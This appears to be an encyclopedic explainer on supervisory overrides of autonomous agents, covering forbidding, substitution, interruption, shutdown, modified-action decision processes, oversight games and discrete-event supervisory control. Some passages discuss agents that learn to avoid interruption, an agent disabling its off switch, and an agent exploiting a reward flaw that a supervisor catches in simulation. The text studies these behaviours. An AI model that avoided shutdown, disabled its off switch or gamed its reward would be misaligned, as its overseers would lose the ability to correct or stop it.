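# Supervisory overrides by a central controller over individual autonomous agents

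## What is a supervisory override?

In a supervisory override, a central controller blocks, replaces or redirects an autonomous agent's chosen action. The agents may be warehouse robots, vehicles, trading programs or software assistants. The controller may be a person, a conventional program or, in some recent systems, a language model. Designers add a controller because agents that each choose sensibly can still interfere with one another, and because a controller that receives reports from all of them can detect problems that no single agent observes.

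Two delivery robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. If the corridor is divided into six cells, robot A is in cell 3, heading right, and robot B is in cell 4, heading left. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021), a paper on planning routes for groups of agents, calls this a corridor conflict, meaning that the two have to cross each other inside the corridor. Each robot is an *agent*, a system that chooses its own actions from what it observes, and it observes little beyond the robot in front of it. The *controller*, the system-level decision maker that can override the robots, receives both of their positions.

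The terms for describing their choices come largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines them in the standard way. A *state* describes the situation, here the two occupied cells, (3, 4). In each state an agent takes an *action*, here forward, wait or back. A *reward* is a number that scores the action taken in that state. Suppose each robot loses one point for every step before it delivers, so that the fastest route scores highest. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The paper assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Robots in corridors usually can't, which is much of the reason for using a controller.

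The *joint action* is the list of actions that all agents take at one moment. Both policies favour going forward, so the robots propose (forward, forward), which would require them to swap cells along the same stretch of floor. Under the usual rules of path finding, described in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026), two agents conflict if they occupy the same point or traverse the same edge at the same timestep. Holding B still does not help, since A would then drive into B's cell. One robot has to reverse, and each scores better if the other does it. The controller lets A's proposal stand and sends B backwards, so B's *executed action* (back) differs from its *proposed action* (forward).

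### Overrides and their neighbours

A supervisory override occurs when a central controller causes an agent to carry out a different action from the one it proposed. A difference with another cause, such as a slipping wheel, does not count. The definition also has to cover changes of goal, where a robot carries out every movement it proposes but heads for a destination that the controller picked. Some formal models treat the intervention as if it were one of the agent's own actions.

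This definition is hard to apply when a controller removes an option before the agent chooses, because there is no rejected proposal to compare with the result. It is sensible to count the removal as an override only when the agent's policy would have picked that option had it been available, since otherwise the removal changes nothing.

A supervisor can also influence agents in several ways milder than overriding them, most of which were present in an early system called TIGER. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes this prototype, in which a human supervisor directs simulated trucks and helicopters as they gather information after a hurricane. The supervisor can give advice, for example to try aid organisations before sending vehicles to the coast. This advice is not an override, because the software treats it as a preference among plans the agent could use anyway,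 and a shortage of resources may prevent the agent from following it. The supervisor can also require an agent to ask permission before it abandons an important survey. Refusing permission is an override, and it makes the software drop that plan and consider the next one in its ranking. Requiring an agent to consult the supervisor about where to put a staging base is not an override, since the agent has not yet made a choice.

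A standing rule is set in advance and often applies to a group. Myers and Morley give the example of an instruction to keep two trucks within fifteen miles of headquarters, which leaves the trucks to decide which two will stay. The rule becomes an override when a controller enforces it against a particular truck that has decided to leave. In a related device, the *intervention rule*, the controller announces in advance how it will respond to what it observes, which may change agents' behaviour without the controller having to act.

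Incentives change how much each action is worth to the agent but leave every action available. For example, a designer might deduct reward for each near-collision. Krasowski and colleagues class such penalties as soft constraints because the agent can still try unsafe actions, especially early in training, and the method gives no formal guarantee about the policy the agent learns.

Ordinary task assignment is harder to distinguish from an override. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) presents the contract net protocol as a classic pattern of central control. A manager announces a task, collects bids from other agents and gives the work to the best bidder. This overrides nobody, because the winner had not decided to do something else. Reassignment, by contrast, can override an agent. *GLocal* (Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues) describes a system in which agents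 negotiate tasks among themselves, but any new plan from the central planner replaces the allocations they already hold. The message to the agent may look the same in both cases, and whether it overrides anything depends on what the agent had already decided.

### What an override can change

Overrides differ in which part of the agent's decision the controller takes over. In the corridor, the controller has five ways to deal with robot B.

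| What the controller changes | In the corridor | What B still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The available actions (forbidding) | "Forward" disappears from B's options | Whether to wait or back up |
| The executed action (substitution) | B proposes "forward" and the controller executes "back" | Its next proposal |
| The policy, for a time (interruption) | B follows a reversing routine until the corridor is clear | Nothing until the routine ends |
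| The goal | B receives a delivery in the opposite direction | Its route and every movement |
| Whether B acts at all (shutdown) | B stops and stays stopped | Nothing |

Forbidding an action may not be enough, since B could wait where it stands and A would still be stuck. The controller must also be able to prevent the action it forbids. An *uncontrollable action* is one it cannot prevent, such as a heavy robot rolling the last half-metre after the stop command arrives. A controller is *maximally permissive* if it forbids only what it must to enforce its rule.

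Krasowski and colleagues call forbidding actions "action masking" and distinguish two forms of substitution, both applied after the agent proposes an action. Action replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a verified safe action, either drawn at random or supplied by a failsafe controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal. Projection works well for steering angles, which are easy to compare, but badly for a set of choices such as forward, wait and back, where "closest" may have no obvious meaning. A *shield* is a controller that checks each proposal and replaces unsafe ones before execution.

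An *interruption* lasts longer. The agent follows another policy for a time and then returns to its own. If the agent is still learning, the interruption may distort what it learns. *Safe interruptibility* means that interruptions during learning do not bias what the agent finally learns.

The five kinds of override cannot be ranked from mild to severe. A change of goal leaves the agent in control of its movements but can make its whole plan worthless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a tunnel rescue in which a person decides that checking for signs of life now comes before delivering supplies, so each affected robot must revise its own objectives. *Physical AI* also notes that shutdown can be unsafe, because stopping one robot may obstruct another or interrupt the carrying of a shared load. Stopping robot B, for instance, would leave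 the corridor still blocked.

### Origins in human supervision

The first supervisors were people. Around 1945 Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside the sealed cell. The operator controlled every movement directly, which works as long as the arm responds at once, but an arm on the Moon would respond to commands from Earth with a delay. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) examined how to design manipulators that could do complicated work in space on command from Earth despite the delay. An operator can cope with the delay by making a small move, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving again, but this is slow. The alternative was to send the machine a goal and let it handle the details with its own sensors. Sheridan's later history of the field, *Teleoperation,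 Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, added that this arrangement helped even without a delay, because a remote arm that is about to drop something must react faster than a distant person can. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) extended the analysis to underwater vehicles.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with a manager who gives general directives that subordinates turn into detailed actions. (In control theory, the term also refers to mathematical methods for computing controllers that restrict what a system can do.) They divided the human supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Intervening meant interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task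 and start another, or to handle an emergency by hand. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. They also stressed that one supervisor could serve many low-level control systems at once.

In that picture the subordinate machines had little to decide. TIGER's trucks and helicopters, by contrast, could adopt, postpone, abandon or hand back tasks, and Myers and Morley let them act without asking unless the supervisor stated otherwise. The next step was to give the supervising role to software as well. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (2006) proposed a design that lets technical systems organise themselves and allows a response to the behaviour that results, which is sometimes completely unexpected.

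### Why agents keep any autonomy

A controller that can overrule every agent could in principle make every decision itself. The oldest reason not to let it is delay, which matters even on Earth. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of drones spread over kilometres, which must respond to a gust of wind sooner than a message can travel to the planner and back. Even if the channel has ample capacity, the information is out of date when it arrives.

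Links also fail, and in some missions designers expect them to. Robots exploring a cave will go beyond the reach of the base station, and a robot that can only follow the station's commands is useless there. Even when a link works, every byte used for coordination competes with the data the robots were sent to collect, as Zhou and Hunt note.

The controller has a wider view, but that view depends on reports that can arrive late. *Physical AI* notes that a late update on who occupies a passage can matter more than gaps in the map of a distant area. In the corridor, a controller whose information is two seconds old might order B to back into a third robot that B's own sensors have already detected.

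Computation also limits central control. Planning conflict-free routes for many agents is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of agents grows. According to Combrink and colleagues, current algorithms can find optimal plans for the low hundreds of agents and suboptimal plans for thousands. Human supervisors can manage far fewer. Myers and Morley thought the relief operation in their simulation was too large and complex for a commander to manage each agent, but that it still needed a commander's guidance.

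### Central, hierarchical and hybrid control

Agents decide the least for themselves under full central control. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) describes a fleet controlled this way, in which a single coordinator keeps the task queue, matches tasks to the robots' capabilities and issues all the commands. The coordinator has the reported state of the whole fleet, and the robots carry out its commands.

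Such a planner would normally prevent the meeting in the corridor. Conflict-based search, the method Combrink and colleagues use for the classical problem, first plans the shortest route for each robot as if it were alone. When two routes clash, it creates two versions of the problem, one that forbids the clashing move to A and one that forbids it to B, and replans the restricted robot's route in each. It always continues with the version whose routes have the lowest total duration, until it reaches one without conflicts. The robots never propose moves, so there are almost no overrides in the strict sense, except when the controller revises its earlier orders. However, the robots depend on the centre, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drone navigation, notes that central planners can compute the best plan for a whole team but lists communication bottlenecks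 and a single point of failure as drawbacks.

A hierarchy spreads the controller over several levels. In Moore's account, agents in the field report to regional coordinators, who send guidance back down, while the top level plans over longer periods and in more abstract terms. An agent decides how to do its own part, and a decision moves up only when it affects several teams. A coordinator for one floor could sort out the two robots without reporting to the building's controller. However, the upper levels work from summaries, which can hide that two teams depend on each other. Sheridan and Hennessy had noticed the same difficulty in human supervision, where loose coupling between levels is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to tell what is happening in an abnormal situation, when a supervisor most needs to intervene.

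In hybrid designs, agents run themselves and the controller intervenes only when needed. *Towards Robust Hybrid Central/Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Chaaban, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2010) describes such a design for a road junction without traffic lights. A car that reaches the junction sends a request, and the controller returns a collision-free path through space and time. The car then drives itself and may stray from the path. At every tick of the simulation, an observer module checks each car's position against its planned path. If they differ, the observer classifies the deviation as an accident, an act of autonomy or both, the controller replans the paths of the affected cars, and a counter increases by one. A car that kept to its path may therefore receive a new one because another car strayed. When the counter reaches a threshold, the controller stops every car and issues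 no new paths. Chaaban and colleagues had so far built only the path planning, so the overrides were untested. Their reported response times, under a millisecond with 200 cars, assume that no car deviates.

Frasheri and colleagues tested a hybrid of local and central replanning in simulations with ten agents, up to 150 tasks and up to seven breakdowns. When an agent broke down, its neighbours first tried to share out its tasks, and they called the central planner only if a task was left unassigned. With one or two breakdowns, calling the planner every time finished the mission soonest, because its plans were better. With more breakdowns, the hybrid was fastest, because all the agents had to wait during each central replanning. The hybrid called the planner between one and three and a half times on average. In the simulations, an agent either works perfectly or not at all, so they don't cover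 an agent that is still active but choosing badly.

Zhou and Hunt start with a central planner in control. It hands a region of the fleet over to self-organisation once the estimated cost of central control exceeds that of local control by a set margin, which keeps the region from switching rapidly back and forth. In their simulation, the fleet replaced its optimal planner with a cruder one when the optimal planner finished fewer than 80 per cent of its batches in time, and abandoned central planning when the cruder one finished fewer than 50 per cent. They simulated only planner overload, and took the running times from benchmark data without moving any robots. Their analysis of how agents return to central control applies beyond overload. The planner is always present when it releases a region, so it can make that decision itself. But if the link has failed or the agents no longer trust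 the planner, it cannot order them to return, and they have to judge from local signals when to accept its commands again.

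## How can an override be written as an agent's own action?

When the controller in the corridor sends robot B backwards, the robot and the controller have each made a decision, but the usual mathematical model of a single agent includes only the agent's. That model, the *Markov decision process*, has the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, plus a function that gives the probability of each next state after an action and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It assumes that the action the agent picks is the one that happens. Researchers who model overrides drop this assumption in different ways. Some rewrite the agent's policy, some insert a step between the policy and the world, and some add the controller as another player.

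We can compare the approaches using a robot at a fork. Its policy chooses left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, but the controller prefers right.

### An imposed policy

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), wanted a person to be able to stop a learning robot without the robot treating the stop as part of its task. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and brings it in, for a reward of 0. If the robot counts these shutdowns as part of the task, it has an unintended reason to stay indoors. Their remedy leaves the robot's observations alone and temporarily changes its behaviour by force, so that it looks as if the robot "decides" on its own to follow a different policy.

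They define an interruption by a triple. The *initiation function* I(h) takes the history h of actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt now. It might return 1 when the robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a specific signal by remote control. The number θ, also between 0 and 1, scales this down, so that the actual probability of an interruption is θ × I(h). The *interruption policy*, written π′ here, supplies the actions in the meantime, such as stepping away from the cliff or stopping all motion. The *interruption operator* combines these with the agent's own policy π:

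INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π′(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose that at the fork θ × I(h) is 0.5 and π′ always goes right. The agent then goes left with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The result is an ordinary policy, so any method for evaluating policies applies to it.

You can't tell from the probabilities of moving right (0.6) and left (0.4) how often the controller changed the robot's action, or even that there was a controller. The controller interrupts half the time, but in a fifth of those cases the robot was about to go right anyway, so the executed action differs from the proposed one only 40 per cent of the time. A robot with no controller that chose right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 would move in the same way.

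When a person presses the stop button, the press reaches the robot as part of the history. θ and I then determine whether the robot switches policy in response, which is why Orseau and Armstrong count both as parts of the agent. They state explicitly that θ is not the chance that a person presses the button. They need θ for learning, because an agent certain to be stopped in some situation may never explore it properly. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards it.

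The formula also has no rule for ending an interruption. It makes a new draw at every step, so a long interruption requires I(h) to stay high. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) added a termination function for drones that a remote pilot or an automatic collision-avoidance system may take over. This function gives the probability that a supervisor returns control after a given number of steps. They also allow several supervisors and set θ to 1, assuming that a takeover always succeeds once started.

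### A step between choice and execution

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, left the policy unchanged and modified the decision process. Their *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the probabilities of the executed actions the *empirical policy*. If nothing interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), so the two policies are the same and the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

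The interruption operator fits this scheme whenever the interruption depends only on the current state. At the fork, the virtual policy is still 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, while the empirical policy is 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right. The function can also describe forbidding, by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and dividing each allowed action's probability by Z, the total probability the policy gave to allowed actions. If the controller forbids left, Z is 0.2, so left gets 0 and right gets 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

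Dividing by Z keeps the relative probabilities of the agent's remaining actions, which may not be what the controller wants. Suppose robot B in the corridor goes forward with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and backs up with probability 0.1. If the controller forbids "forward", B waits with probability 2/3 and backs up with probability 1/3, so the corridor will probably stay blocked for another step. If the controller instead replaces each "forward" with "back", B waits with probability 0.2 and backs up with probability 0.8. Both are valid choices of P_A. If an agent never takes any allowed action, Z is zero and the division fails, so the designer has to specify a fallback.

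Because P_A takes the whole policy as an input, the model can cover supervisors that the interruption operator cannot describe. Langlois and Everitt show this with a small environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earns one point more than completing the task honestly, and either choice earns two points more in reality than in simulation. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the real action with "abort", which carries a three-point penalty. The override therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt suggest that a supervisor could also try to interpret the internal activity of a neural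 network and let the agent proceed only if satisfied.

Because the model is so general, it does not show who or what changed the action. Langlois and Everitt also use it for faulty motors, physical damage and errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheap hardware. A slipping wheel and a supervisor's veto can have the same P_A, though only the veto is an override, so anyone using the model has to add the controller in words.

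Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found a further ambiguity in the original diagram of the model. Its arrow from the modification to the policy could suggest that the agent observes the override before choosing. They redrew the diagram with the executed action as a chance variable between the agent's decision and the next state. In their version, an agent may adapt to how overrides generally work, but it cannot make a decision depend on whether the controller will override that particular decision.

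### The controller as a player

*The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* (Park and van der Schaar, 2011) models the controller as a player with its own actions. Each user of a wireless network gains by transmitting more, although all would gain if everyone transmitted less. The users are players 1 to N, and the controller, called an *intervention device*, is player 0, with action set A₀. A manager first announces an intervention rule, which gives the probability of each device action after each signal the device might observe. The users then choose their actions, and the device receives a signal about those choices and acts according to the rule. Every player's payoff can depend on the device's action as well as the users' actions.

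In *type-1 intervention*, the device acts in the same way as the users. Park and van der Schaar describe a channel whose quality falls as total usage rises. Each user's payoff is the quality multiplied by that user's own usage. In their two-user example, quality is 12 minus total usage. If both users transmit at level 3, quality is 6 and each earns 18. If the device then transmits at level 2, quality drops to 4 and each earns 12.

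In *type-2 intervention*, the device is a gatekeeper that controls what the users can get. In the example, quality is either high or low, and the gatekeeper either lets the service run or stops it completely. If quality is 5 and both users transmit at level 1, each earns 5 when the service runs and nothing when the gatekeeper stops it. A server that drops only some of the packets it receives intervenes less severely.

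Only a type-2 device overrides anyone in the sense used so far. A type-1 device leaves every user's transmission unchanged but makes the result worse. At the fork, a type-1 controller might send another, slow robot into the left passage. The first robot would still go left with probability 0.8, unless the announced rule led it to choose a different policy. A type-2 controller might close a door whenever a sensor detects a left turn, forcing the robot right. If the sensor detects nine left turns in ten, the robot goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and right with probability 0.92. With a perfect sensor, the probabilities are 0 and 1, the same as if the controller had forbidden left turns.

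| Treatment of the fork | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Interruption to "right" with probability 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Forbidding "left" | 0 | 1 |
| Type 1: obstructing the left passage, policy unchanged | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Type 2: a door whose sensor detects 90% of left turns | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Making the controller a player does not by itself let it override every action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI system and a human overseer who move at the same time. The AI system chooses whether to "play" its proposed action or "ask", and the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human's oversight process takes over only if the system asks and the human oversees, so by design a "play" cannot be overridden. Suppose the robot at the fork asks half the time, whatever it proposes, and the human always oversees and turns left into right. The robot again goes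 left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. But it now chooses when it can be overridden, whereas under the interruption operator it had to yield whenever the designer's rule required it.

### In the agent or in the environment

A modeller can often move an override across the line between the agent and its surroundings. The interruption at the fork could instead be a property of the building, where choosing left leads left half the time and right half the time, and choosing right always leads right. If T gives the original probabilities of the next state, the new ones for left are

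T′(next | fork, left) = 0.5 T(next | fork, left) + 0.5 T(next | fork, right)

and those for right stay the same. The reward needs the same averaging. The robot keeps its policy of 0.8 and 0.2, the model now treats each choice as executed, and the robot still ends up in the left passage 40 per cent of the time.

The placement matters because some learning algorithms adapt to the environment but ignore changes to their own actions. Langlois and Everitt illustrate this with two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. A designer would want the agent to disregard the possibility of being stopped but account for the drunkenness. With an algorithm of this kind, the designer would therefore put the supervisor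 in P_A and the whisky in the environment.

Langlois and Everitt point out that an override can be written this way only if it depends on the policy only through the agent's choice in the current state. The supervisor who runs the agent in simulation does not meet this condition. Two agents may both exploit the flaw in reality, but the supervisor will stop only the one that also exploits it in simulation. An environment that receives only the current choice cannot treat the two agents differently.

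When an override forbids an action, "the choice in the current state" has to include the probabilities in the agent's policy at that moment, as well as the action drawn from them. If the controller forbids "forward", robot B waits twice as often as it backs up because its own policy favoured waiting by two to one. A robot with the opposite preference would mostly back up after the same forbidden proposal. The environment could not reproduce this difference if it received only the proposed action.

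Overrides that depend on the past raise a similar difficulty. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) describes a supervisor that may disable an action when the agent has reached a state by one route but allow it when the agent has come by another. That rule cannot be expressed using the current state alone. The standard solution is to add the route to the state, which creates many more states. Conrad and colleagues instead let P_A depend directly on the history, which also suits drones that observe only part of their surroundings.

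Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared the two placements for action projection, which picks the safe action closest to the proposal. In the "safe environment" version, the agent proposes any action and the environment corrects it, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. In the "safe policy" version, the correction is the last stage of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how the corrected action changes with the proposal. They proved that the best achievable value is the same in both versions, assuming that the safe actions form a convex set, so that there is always a single closest one. For some algorithms with randomised policies, the individual learning updates are also identical.

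The updates differ for deterministic policies because the correction can map many proposals to the same action. If the speed limit is 5 metres per second, proposals of 6 and 9 both become 5 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 6 was closer to being acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. In their experiments it did more harm in the safe-policy version, although with suitable additions the safe-policy version could match or beat an improved safe-environment version.

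Markgraf and colleagues mean something different by "in the agent" than Orseau and Armstrong do, which is why the two papers seem to conflict. The two versions that Markgraf and colleagues compare have an equal optimum, and both maximise the reward earned with the correction in force. Orseau and Armstrong moved the interruption into the agent to change what it learns, because they want it to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Writing the interruption into the agent is not enough to achieve this, and they prove that a policy chosen to earn the most reward under interruption may still avoid the situations in which interruptions happen.

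### What a shared notation buys and hides

Writing an override as the agent's own action lets a designer calculate how much reward the agent loses to it. Suppose the robot earns 10 for going left and 6 for going right. Its expected reward is 9.2 without an override, 7.6 with the interruption and 6 if the controller forbids left. The designer can compare the two overrides without building a new model. Some control theorists go further and write the controller and agent as programs in one language.

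But the calculation uses the robot's reward. The controller may prefer right because of a spill in the left passage, and a reward for fast delivery may not account for spills. Neither the interruption operator nor P_A represents the controller's reasons. Park and van der Schaar represent them by giving the manager a separate payoff, which it chooses the rule to maximise. In both of their examples, this payoff equals the users' average, so the manager has no conflict with the users as a group, but it can still conflict with a single user who wants to transmit more.

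Notation can also make it look as if the controller and the agent have the same information. In Conrad and colleagues' formulas, the drone's policy and every supervisor depend on the same history, with the proviso that each uses only the part available to it. This proviso matters a great deal in practice, because an onboard collision-avoidance system may detect a hazard that is missing from the network data used by a policy on the ground, and a remote pilot may know about airspace restrictions that the aircraft has no data on. In Conrad and colleagues' simulations, one supervisor works from the same limited observations as the drone's policy and another has the true movements of all the aircraft, yet both enter the equations in the same way.

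A controller with a wider view can still lack good information about the agents. The gatekeeper in Park and van der Schaar's example observes only the quality of the service. In one of their settings, quality is low 10 per cent of the time even when both users hold back, so a gatekeeper that responds to low quality will sometimes cut off users who did nothing wrong. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this gap by giving the human and the AI system a private parameter each. If the system plays without asking, it does not observe whether the human was willing to oversee, so it learns nothing about the human from that round.

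A record of who chose each action would at least show which movements were the agent's own. Conrad and colleagues record this with a marker that is 0 when the drone's policy chose the executed action and the supervisor's number otherwise. Instead of this marker, the policy receives its own last proposal and a flag showing whether someone replaced that proposal, because in practice a navigation system may be unable to find out who intervened or why.

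The equations also don't specify when the agents learn of the rule. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents select their policies, when the agents can adapt, from those made afterwards, when they cannot. The manager of an intervention game announces the rule in advance so that the agents can adapt to it. A door installed overnight at the fork would have the same P_A as one announced a month earlier, but only the advance announcement could change the robot's 0.8 and 0.2.

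## Which overrides leave agents the most freedom?

Stopping both robots for good would prevent every collision in the corridor, but neither would deliver anything. The harder task is to enforce a rule while forbidding as little as possible. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) founded a branch of control theory in which this task has an exact solution if the agents' behaviour consists of separate events and the designer has a model of everything that can happen. In this theory, the controller only disables some of the possible next events, and the agents choose among the rest.

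### What a controller can enforce

The theory describes a group of agents by the sequences of events they can generate, such as "A enters cell 3, B loads a parcel, A breaks down". Only the order of events matters, so the basic model has no clock and no probabilities. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham write L for the set of all sequences that can occur, finished or unfinished. They divide events into controllable events, Σ_c, which the controller can disable, and uncontrollable events, Σ_u, which it can't. Entering a cell is usually controllable, while breakdowns and lost messages are not. After each event, the controller lists the events allowed next, and this list must always include all the uncontrollable ones.

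Let K be the set of sequences that the designer wants to permit, and let K̄ contain every beginning of a sequence in K. Then K is *controllable* if

K̄Σ_u ∩ L ⊆ K̄

K̄Σ_u is the set of all permitted beginnings followed by one uncontrollable event, and intersecting it with L keeps only the sequences that can actually occur. The condition requires every uncontrollable event that can follow a permitted beginning to keep the sequence within the permitted set. If the condition fails, the agents can obey the rule up to some point and then break it through an event that nobody can stop, so no controller can enforce K exactly.

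The designer also marks which sequences complete a task. The controlled system is *nonblocking* if, whatever the agents have done so far, they can still complete a task. Requiring this rules out the controller that stops everyone, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents ever finish. Two robots can shuffle back and forth forever and still meet the requirement, as long as a delivery always remains possible.

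When K is not controllable, the designer must choose a smaller set, and there is always a single largest controllable one. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are both controllable parts of K. Any beginning in their union comes from one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event follows, the result is still a beginning in K₁, because K₁ is controllable, so it is also in the union. The union is therefore controllable too. Merging all the controllable parts of K gives one that contains every other, and the maximally permissive controller enforces exactly that set. If this set is empty, no controller can keep the agents within K.

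### Computing it by deleting states

Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to find this largest set by repeated trimming, which ends after finitely many rounds if the system has finitely many states. The computation uses an *automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with one arrow for each event that can occur in a state. If the rule depends on the past, the states have to record the relevant part of it, such as whether a delay has already occurred. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, give a version that works directly on the states:

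1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
3. Delete every state from which the agents cannot finish without passing through a deleted state.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2, because an uncontrollable event may now lead from a remaining state to a newly deleted one.
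5. Disable every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one. If the initial state is gone, no safe and nonblocking controller exists.

The designer deletes only states that no safe and nonblocking controller could let the agents reach, so the resulting controller forbids no more than it must. This is all done in advance. While the agents are running, the controller only looks up which events to allow in the current state.

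Wonham and Ramadge's procedure ends after at most mn rounds, where m is the number of states in the agents' automaton and n is the number in the specification's. m can be very large because each state of the group combines the states of all its members. Ten robots with six possible positions each have about 60 million combined states, so designers of large systems split the controller into parts or compute it on a simplified model.

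### The express shipment

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018), in *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, use the example of an agent that takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. Road i leads from the warehouse to a junction, L1. From there, the agent can take road a to L2 and then either b1 or b2 to the café, or road c to L3 and then road d to the café. Road b2 is open only to shipments that travel at night, as this one does. On arrival, the agent unloads the shipment and gets a signature. The controller can disable any of these actions, but bad weather or road maintenance may cause a delay at L3, and both kinds of delay are uncontrollable. The specification requires a signed delivery and, because this is an express shipment, no delay.

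Step 1 deletes the states in which a delay has occurred. Step 2 deletes L3, because a delay can happen there whatever the controller does. L1 stays, because the agent can get from L1 to L3 only by road c, which the controller can disable. Step 3 deletes nothing, because the agent can still finish by road a. Step 5 disables road c at L1. The controller leaves the choice between b1 and b2 to the agent.

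The journey along i, c and d breaks no rule if the weather holds, but the controller forbids it because the agent could meet a delay after taking i and c. If road a did not exist, the agent would have no permitted way to continue from L1. Step 3 would then delete L1 and the warehouse, and no controller could meet the specification. The basic theory has no way to express that a designer might accept a small risk of delay, so road c stays closed even if delays affect only one trip in ten thousand.

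### Agent and controller in one formalism

The controller's instructions depend only on the events so far, so Ramadge and Wonham can write the controller as another automaton and run it in parallel with the agents' automaton. An event occurs only if both automata have an arrow for it in their current states, and both then follow their arrows. The controller disables an event by having no arrow for it, but it must have an arrow for every uncontrollable event that the agents could generate.

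Several agents can also be combined into one automaton. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each animal has its own doors. The combined automaton has 25 states, one for each pair of positions. The controller can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals out of the same room and ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms. The computed controller needs only two states. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. Once one leaves, the controller shuts the other in. A maximally permissive controller can therefore leave one agent with no freedom, because the theory maximises the set of joint behaviours regardless of how that freedom is divided between the agents.

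De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012), in *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, replaced the automata with programs in ConGolog, a logic-based language for describing what agents can do. One program contains the agent's possible behaviours, with its choices left open, and the other contains the behaviours that the controller accepts. If the controller could prevent any action, it could simply run the two programs in step and allow only the actions that both permit. When it cannot prevent some actions, it also has to look ahead. De Giacomo and colleagues compare this to a babysitter who cannot stop a child from getting muddy outdoors and so has to keep the child indoors.

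Their method requires that the actions taken so far determine what remains of each program. "Do a, and then either b or c" meets this requirement, but "do a and then b, or do a and then c" does not, because after a the remaining program could be just b or just c. Each program then corresponds to a set of action sequences, and the argument about merging controllable sets still holds. Banihashemi and colleagues write the shipment example this way. The programs can refer to an unlimited number of objects, which a finite automaton cannot do, but deleting states one by one may then never end. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore describe the formula for the maximally permissive controller as "more of a specification than a conventional program".

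A shared formalism also lets a modeller move the controller into the agents, much as an override can be moved between an agent and its environment. Seow, Pham and colleagues proved in *Coordination Planning* that a central controller of this kind is mathematically equivalent to a set of modules inside the agents, provided the agents message one another about the relevant events.

### Permissive according to which model?

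The guarantee of maximal permissiveness is relative to a model and a specification. If the designer forgets that delays can happen at L3, the same procedure will leave road c open, and the controller will still be "maximally permissive". If the shipment is not express, road c should be open.

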